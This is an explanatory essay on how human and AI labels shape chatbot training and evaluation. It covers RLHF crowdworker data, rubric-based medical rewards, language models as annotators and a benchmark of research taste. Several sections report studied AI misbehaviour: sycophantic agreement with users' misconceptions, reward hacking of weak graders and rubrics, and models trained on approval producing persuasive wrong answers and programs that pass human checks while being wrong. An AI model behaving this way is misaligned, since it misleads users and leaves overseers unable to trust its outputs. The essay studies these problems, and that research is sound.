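Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit when collecting data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers chose which workers to keep based on how well they wrote, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. At one stage, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. When the researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

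For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the more harmful of two replies. Bai and colleagues later thought this was a poor way to teach good behaviour, because the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few of how to decline a request well.

Anthropic told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The reward models had a similar weakness. In one test, they scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections far above an admission of ignorance, although the explanation gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The researchers had written that explanation, and it may have scored well partly because it was unlike the machine-written answers in the models' training data.

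Even so, this training made chatbots much more useful. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where an annotator can compare the answer with a given text, such as summarising, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

### Confident answers

The main experiments on what annotators reward when they can't check an answer are from 2023 and 2024. Annotators may still have the same habits, although the models in those experiments are obsolete.

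In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A second group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then had models write 1,500 more texts, some under a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and others under one to sound cautious. For comparison, the researchers themselves checked 300 texts for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the authoritative texts. By the researchers' count, the cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than texts written without either instruction, partly because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers marked more errors in the cautious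 texts.

Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't establish that confident wording raised the quality ratings, because good answers may also sound confident. The hidden instructions are better evidence, though the researchers who supplied the "expert" labels knew what the experiment was testing.

### Agreeable answers

Annotators can also see at a glance whether an answer agrees with the user. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree too readily. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then tested which features predicted the annotators' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature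 changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

In a second experiment, crowdworkers who could not look anything up saw two replies to a user who believed one of 266 misconceptions. One reply agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Across all 266, it scored the agreeing reply higher 95% of the time when the correction came without an explanation. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

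Later work has found a weaker effect. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. A language model graded how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether that claim was valid.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
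|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | −2.3 |

The remaining pairs were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement was also appropriate, because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that whether people teach chatbots to flatter depends on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose the answer they like, while the Community Alignment project set out to study people's values.

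A weak preference in the data can have a strong effect on a chatbot. In Anthropic's data, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, annotators chose it 59% of the time. A program that scored answers by this preference and always kept the higher-scoring of two otherwise equal answers would choose the agreeable one every time. Training does not select answers this strictly, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not measure how much it magnifies the preference, because they did not train a chatbot on these datasets.

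They also found a cause of inappropriate agreement that does not involve annotators. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised such agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

### Does training on approval make errors harder to spot?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether chatbots learn to win approval without getting better at the task. The chatbots answered questions about long stories and solved programming problems, both with known answers. For the stories, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgments of arguments about the stories. Chatbots were rewarded for programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

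The researchers then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge answers about the stories, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
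|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate than before. Wrong answers about the stories came with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented quotations. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

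The size of these effects is doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models did not receive the stories. Under these conditions, the model's accuracy could hardly improve, but its arguments could become more persuasive.

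Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy was near chance, and they still saw no reward hacking. They did not test the other two versions or repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people.

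Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary training misleads people. They better fit an extreme case in which the grader can't see the evidence and can reward an argument only for how convincing it sounds. Even in that case, the effect seems to depend on the model.

### Experts who write rubrics

Giving annotators more time or better sources would help with some of these problems, but a crowdworker with a medical textbook would still lack a doctor's expertise. AI companies increasingly pay professionals to write rubrics, which a model can apply to thousands of answers.

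OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests chatbots on 5,000 conversations about health, using rubrics written by physicians (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). Each criterion adds points for something the answer should do or subtracts them for something it should avoid (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many.

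*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written health answers. The typical answer had 12 criteria, with a range of 2 to 48. About 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and 70% described something the answer should include.

Suppose a user reports sudden chest pain, and a physician writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 |
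| Asks about other symptoms | +5 |
| Explains possible causes | +3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 |
| Advises waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 |

The score is the points earned divided by the 20 positive points available. An answer that says only "Call an ambulance now" in technical language gets 10/20, or 50%. An answer that asks about symptoms, explains causes and uses plain language but never mentions an ambulance also gets 50%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this a general weakness of adding up points, because a model can miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easy ones. One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them.

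### How far do physicians agree?

Physicians graded 29,511 answers against HealthBench's consensus criteria, with about two physicians per answer. GPT-4.1, which applies the rubrics, matched their grades with a macro-F1 of about 0.71. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common verdict does not dominate. Mahmoud and colleagues report 0.79 to 0.81 for three stronger models against experts in medicine and science, and they place this within the range of agreement between human experts on HealthBench and a similar test.

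Agreement between physicians also depends on the answers they grade. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, a group of 90 mostly junior physicians and a more senior group of 45 applied the same rubrics to answers from 11 models. The two groups' grades matched poorly (a macro-F1 below 0.6) in 28.6% of cases for answers from Claude Opus 4.6, but in only 5.3% to 6.5% for the three models with the highest agreement.

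Specific criteria seem to give more consistent results than broad ratings. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), rubric items written for a particular case gave more reproducible results than several general ratings of a consultation. For *DischargeBench* (2026), two physicians rated the same 20 conversations on qualities such as clarity. They gave nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5, so their scores were close but could not reliably rank the conversations.

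All these figures measure reliability, or whether physicians agree that an answer meets a criterion. They don't show whether a second physician would have written the same criteria. In the chest-pain example, two doctors could agree perfectly about which answers asked about other symptoms but disagree about whether asking deserves half as many points as calling an ambulance.

The choice of questions can also introduce errors. According to the feature on 凤凰网, AI companies sometimes want rubrics only for requests that current models fail. This selects for faulty rubrics, as a similar filter selected for wrong official answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

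### What rubrics leave out

A rubric used for training becomes a reward, which models can exploit just as they can a reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. One version of the training used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the researchers had three leading models check whether the small model deserved credit on the criteria where it had just begun to earn it.

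With the weak grader, the share of new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

Better grading did not solve the other problem, which was in the rubrics. In the medical training with the strong grader, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their ratings without the rubric changed as follows, on a scale from 1 to 7.

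| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model's HealthBench score rose throughout the same training, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is that rubrics mostly list things to include. An expert can list the five facts an answer should mention, but not every false or irrelevant statement it might add. In the rubrics they used for training, 90.2% of the points were for including something, and 8.6% depended on avoiding a fault or on the grader checking that a claim was true. The figures for HealthBench were 76.1% and 22.5%. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

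This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the balance of the rubrics. Also, a model wrote the training rubrics, so the results may be worse than they would be with expert-written rubrics. HealthBench's physicians balanced their criteria better, though still unevenly. The judges that preferred the original answers were models too. Asking physicians to compare the two sets of answers without a rubric would show whether patients would be worse off.

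Several papers propose fixes. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in rubrics and corrects them before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides randomly chosen criteria at each step so that the rubric varies during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* and *MetaRubric* both use stronger models to measure success. This can show that the trained model no longer fools a weak grader, but not that a specialist would approve of its answers.

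### Can tests and AI assistance replace the experts?

When a program can check an answer, an annotator's opinion matters much less. Mahmoud and colleagues describe training on checkable rewards as highly effective in mathematics and programming. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of approval. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

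AI can also take over some of the judging. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but not for harmlessness, and by the time of Claude 2, a model supplied the harmlessness judgments. Sharma and colleagues reduced sycophancy without collecting new labels. They added a user's request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation they showed the reward model, which then selected less sycophantic replies. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong grader gave about one-seventh as much undeserved credit as the weak one. If models can apply a rubric about as consistently as physicians, it makes little sense to pay physicians to apply it to every answer.

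But someone still has to write the tests, and writing good ones takes expertise too. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues' experiment came with an average of 34 tests each, written by people without a time limit. A reward based on the two easiest tests produced programs that could pass simple checks and still be wrong. In one example, a program passed all the tests its human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. An untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test. For much medical or legal advice, nobody has found a test that a computer can run.

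AI judges also depend on whoever writes their criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with pairs of rubrics, one emphasising a value such as empathy or supportiveness and the other playing it down. After 1,000 steps, emphasising these values had raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. But many developers would want a chatbot to be empathetic and supportive, and the model became more sycophantic even though no human annotator had chosen flattering answers.

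## Can language models do the labelling?

*ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers at labelling tweets and news articles, for instance by topic or by the writer's stance. ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average, and it cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of what the crowdworkers cost. Accuracy meant agreement with trained research assistants, whose labels served as the gold standard. ChatGPT's labels were also more consistent than the assistants', but its consistency was measured between two runs of the same program and theirs between two different people.

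That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, and researchers now use language models for much harder labelling. GPT-4 rated all of O\*NET's job tasks as early as 2023. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) reports that models often agree with human coders as closely as expert coders agree with one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about that level of agreement when Kunilovskaya and colleagues used it to audit papers. Models can also beat experts where the right answer is known independently. In a study by Törnberg that Pita cites, GPT-4 identified the political affiliation of social media users from their messages with 93% accuracy, better than expert coders, partly by using indirect clues such as quotations from the Bible.

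If any careful reader could check a label, such as whether an advertisement mentions SQL, there is now little reason to pay people to read all three million advertisements. Constructs are harder, because the only available check is usually whether the model agrees with people.

### Agreeing for the wrong reasons

A model and a person can agree because both rely on the same misleading clue. Matz and colleagues, whose study Pita describes, had ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and score how attracted the speakers were to each other. The model's scores correlated with the human raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couple had exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. Checking the model only against the human raters would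 have overstated its accuracy.

A model's errors can also differ between groups of people. Ashwin and colleagues had four language models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 categories that trained sociologists had developed. The best model's average F1 score was only 0.41. In ten categories, the errors were related to who was being interviewed. Errors in labelling low ambition for a child's education differed by 48% between refugees and hosts, and by 49% between parents of sons and parents of daughters. Differences that large could lead a researcher to report the opposite of what the interviews contained.

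The same researchers trained an ordinary classifier on the sociologists' labels, and its errors were biased in only one category. Pita concludes that the task's difficulty did not cause the language models' bias. That is reasonable, but the classifier had an advantage because it was judged against the same sociologists who labelled its training data. The comparison shows that the text contained enough information to reproduce the sociologists' judgments, but not that those judgments were right.

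### The definition or the model's own idea of the term

A person who labels advertisements for the teamwork project can read that a mention of friendly colleagues does not count as "requires teamwork", and then forget this by the fiftieth advertisement. A language model may make a similar mistake because it has seen "teamwork" in a vast number of texts, and its answer may reflect that ordinary usage more than the definition it was given.

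In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2025) tested whether language models can follow real codebooks for protests, political violence and party manifestos. Political scientists often define such terms more narrowly than ordinary speakers do. One useful test in their framework swaps the names of categories while keeping the definitions. If the definition of a protest now appears under the name "riot", a model should label protests "riot" if it follows the codebook rather than the ordinary meaning of the name. The small open models they studied, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, had difficulty following the codebooks, though further training on labelled examples improved them substantially. Much larger models probably follow definitions better, but a team can check this by running the swap on its own categories in an afternoon.

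Worked examples may not convey the definition either. Pita cites an experiment in which Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones. Across twelve combinations of model and set-up, performance fell by at most 5%, so the examples had mostly triggered an ability the models already had. Those models are from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may depend more on the labels.

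Pita proposes a method, "grain calibration", for finding out what a model's labels depend on. Instead of asking one question, the researcher splits the construct into the conditions that its theory requires. For the teamwork project, the conditions could be:

1. Does the advertisement refer to working with other people?
2. Do the worker's main tasks depend on continuing coordination with them?
3. Is this more than a description of a pleasant atmosphere?

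The model answers each question yes or no and quotes the words that justify its answer. A simple formula then combines the answers into a label:

log-odds of "requires teamwork" = w₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃

Each c is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the researcher fits the weights w to labels from people. If nearly all the weight falls on the first question, the formula's labels mostly reflect whether an advertisement mentions colleagues, even if they closely match the human labels. The researcher rewrites the questions and refits the formula until the weights make sense under the definition. She also compares the formula's labels with those the model gives when asked directly. A large gap suggests that the model's direct answer uses something the theory leaves out.

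All the paper's evidence comes from other people's experiments, and Pita leaves a demonstration of the method to a later paper. One reason to doubt the method is that people still can't inspect how the model answers each small question, and a quotation that supports an answer may not be what produced it. The weights also depend on the human labels. If the annotators said yes whenever they saw "team player", the formula will put its weight on the first question even if the model recognises teamwork perfectly. Pita accepts that a strange pattern of weights could come from either the model or the annotators. Still, the method gives researchers specific weights to debate, which a single agreement score does not.

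### Prompts that change the conclusion

People usually ignore small changes in the wording of guidelines, but models can be much more sensitive to them. In several studies that Pita reviews, models looked for appeals to authority, one of the themes in a psychological theory of moral values, in online comments. When GPT-4 got a separate yes-or-no question for each theme, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as appeals to authority. In another study, it chose from all the themes at once, and people had given the same label to at most 19% of the comments it labelled "authority". In a third study, the model used the label 96% more often than people did. After researchers added worked examples to the prompt, it used the label 38% less often than people did on the same comments.

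Some of this may be due to the construct itself, since even the best human annotator had an F1 score of only 0.67 against the others. The best model scored just 0.25, though. The same prompt changes made little difference to labels for "care", a theme about suffering on which people agree more.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such choices would mislead a researcher. The team repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models and many prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one group's texts have some feature more often than another's, and compared the results with those from human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and smaller models did so for about half.

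The wrong conclusions included missed effects, effects that did not exist, and effects in the wrong direction. Suppose that 50% of hospital jobs and 46% of bank jobs require teamwork. With one prompt, the model misses a fifth of the hospital jobs that require teamwork, because hospitals describe it in clinical terms, but misses none of the bank jobs. It then finds teamwork in 40% of hospital jobs and 46% of bank jobs, which reverses the comparison. Most of its labels are still right, so its overall accuracy is unlikely to reveal the problem.

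A dishonest researcher could try several models and prompts and publish the combination that gave the desired answer. Baumann and colleagues found that this was easy with a handful of rewordings. Even a researcher who tries only one prompt in good faith cannot tell whether it was a lucky choice. More accurate models reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it, and the risk was lower for large effects than for those near the threshold of statistical significance. Baumann and colleagues again used human labels as the standard, so some of the "wrong" conclusions could be due to the human labellers' mistakes.

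### When may a model replace annotators?

People agree with each other much more on some tasks than on others, so no fixed level of agreement with human labels can show whether a language model can do the labelling. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead tests whether the model would fit into a group of annotators at least as well as one of its members. The test needs at least three people and perhaps 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled.

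1. Leave one annotator out, say Ana. For each item, check whether her label or the model's is closer to the labels of the remaining annotators.
2. Count how often the model does at least as well as Ana, and how often she does at least as well as the model.
3. The model wins against Ana if a statistical test shows that its rate is not below hers by more than a chosen allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the people are crowdworkers and 0.2 when they are experts, because replacing experts saves more money.
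4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and the models passed on some datasets and failed on others. The prompt also affected whether a model passed. A researcher therefore has to run the test on the task, model and prompt she intends to use.

The test is a clear improvement on quoting a kappa, since it compares the model with what a real annotator would have contributed. But the other annotators are still the standard. If Ana is the only one who knows that scaffolders work in crews, she will score lower than a model that misses this like everybody else. A model could also pass on average while making more errors about refugees than hosts, or the reverse. Passing justifies replacing those particular annotators, so its value depends on how well they were chosen.

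### Judging research proposals

A correct label is much harder to define when the item is a research idea. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals. The paper estimates that other researchers would match those labels 77% of the time.

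The labels came from ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in total, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

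| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would give 50%, so overall the researchers' preferences predicted one another's no better than chance, before or after discussion. Only judgments made with strong confidence after discussion were clearly better, and there were just 65 such comparisons. Baig and colleagues built the test from these confident judgments, keeping only pairs in which one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and used that researcher's preference as the gold label.

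The 77% estimate is indirect, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score at random from one of the two researchers in the other discussion group, then checked whether the proposal with the higher score also had the gold label. Ties did not count. They could make this comparison for 85 pairs. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

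With only 92 pairs, luck has a large effect on the models' scores. If 19 models had firm preferences unrelated to the researchers', the worst would typically score about 40% and the best about 60%. The actual scores ranged from about 41% to 60%. Fable 5's result may still be more than luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time.

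Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The models' scores are therefore hard to explain as a simple lack of ability.

Some of the gap between models and people may come from the models applying a different definition of a good proposal, as in Halterman and Keith's experiments. The instructions told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models received the same instructions but often used that criterion anyway. It appeared to drive 42% of their written justifications when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 scored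 69%, not far below the human estimate. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

### What the experts' labels establish

The 77% shows that these researchers share some idea of what a good proposal looks like, at least when they feel sure. It doesn't show that the proposals they preferred would lead to better research, because nobody carried them out. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

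The scale is also odd. A score of 1 meant that a proposal was comparable to a typical language model's, and a 5 meant that it was comparable to a full-time safety researcher's. Since a model had written all of the proposals, a researcher who marked down anything that sounded like a chatbot would have been following the instructions. Some of the agreement between researchers could therefore reflect their judgments of style.

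Recordings of the discussions partly explain why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More care or more reading could fix these. Another 23% were about facts that nobody yet knew, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% were about how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success. For the factual disagreements, running the experiments would be more informative than asking a fifth researcher.

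Other projects replace the experts' opinion with something that happened later, and each has a different idea of "research taste".

| Test | What counts as good judgment |
|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Preferring the proposals that researchers prefer |
| *TastyBench* | Predicting which papers will gain citations fastest |
| *IdeaTaste* (2026) | Proposing what researchers went on to publish |

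Citations and publications are proxy labels, and they depend on fashion as well as quality. *TastyBench* acknowledges that citation speed may be a flawed measure. *IdeaTaste* compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from the literature up to 2025, with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the topics researchers were working on but rarely their specific approaches. This comparison could penalize a model for a good idea that nobody had tried. However, experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that no human paper shared. That is evidence against the models having lost points for good ideas, but it makes expert opinion the standard again.

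Experimental results are a better standard where they exist, and Baig and colleagues cite earlier studies that used them. Nobody has such results for the 92 pairs of safety proposals, so a model's near-chance score on those pairs is weak evidence that it has bad judgment about research in general.

### Correcting a model with a small expert sample

Often a team needs only an overall figure, such as the share of job advertisements that ask for a skill, and not a correct label for every advertisement. It can then have a model label all the advertisements, have experts label a small random sample, and use the difference between the two sets of labels on that sample to correct the model's estimate.

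Suppose a model finds a skill in 40% of 10,000 advertisements. Experts label 500 of them, chosen at random, and find the skill in 30%. The model had found it in 38% of the same 500. It therefore overstated the share by 8 percentage points in the sample, and the corrected estimate is

40% + (30% − 38%) = 32%

The model marked the skill as present in a smaller share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few advertisements with the skill. The corrected figure adjusts for this, unlike the experts' 30%, which the team could have reported without using the model.

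How much the model helps depends on how often it disagrees with the experts on individual advertisements. Both models below overstate the share by 8 points in the sample, but one makes many more mistakes in each direction.

| Method | Model says yes, experts say no | Model says no, experts say yes | Estimate and 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' 500 labels only | | | 30% ± 4.0 |
| Correction with a fairly good model | 50 | 10 | 32% ± 3.0 |
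| Correction with a poor model | 125 | 85 | 32% ± 5.6 |

With the fairly good model, 500 expert labels are about as useful as 920 expert labels without a model. The team would do better to throw away the poor model's labels, or to use a version of the method that gives them less weight.

The sample must be random. If the team sends its experts the 500 easiest advertisements, or only those for programmers, the model may overstate the share by 2 points in that sample and by 15 in the rest, which would make the correction wrong. Experts can label more of some kinds of advertisement than others, as long as the team knows each advertisement's chance of selection and adjusts for it. The correction applies only to the total and doesn't identify which of the model's 4,000 yes answers are mistakes, so it would not help a firm that uses those answers to match applicants with jobs. A separate estimate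 for nurses needs enough nursing advertisements in the sample, and 500 advertisements spread over hundreds of occupations would include only one or two from each.

Baumann and colleagues tested several such corrections and found that they led to fewer false positives but more missed effects. This is because a margin of error that accounts for labelling errors is wider than one that treats 10,000 model labels as correct.

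The method also carries over the experts' errors. Suppose the experts counted "team player" as a requirement, and only 20% of the 500 jobs required teamwork. The correct estimate would be 40% + (20% − 38%) = 22%, but the team would still report 32%, with the same margin of error. As Pita points out, this kind of statistical correction cannot reveal that the labels measure the wrong construct. But the team has only 500 advertisements to check, so it could realistically ask the people who do those jobs.
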